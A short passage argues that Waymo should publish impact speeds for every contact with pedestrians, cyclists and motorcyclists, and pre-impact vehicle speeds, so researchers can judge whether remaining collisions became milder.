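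Publishing the impact speed of every contact with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, including contacts that cause no injury, would let researchers see whether a new objective made the remaining collisions milder. Waymo already estimates the change in speed in its crashes and reports that it was below 1 mph in 41 percent of them, but this figure excludes crashes with these road users. Researchers would also need the vehicle's speed a few seconds before impact, since in a case like Santa Monica that may determine whether a collision happens.
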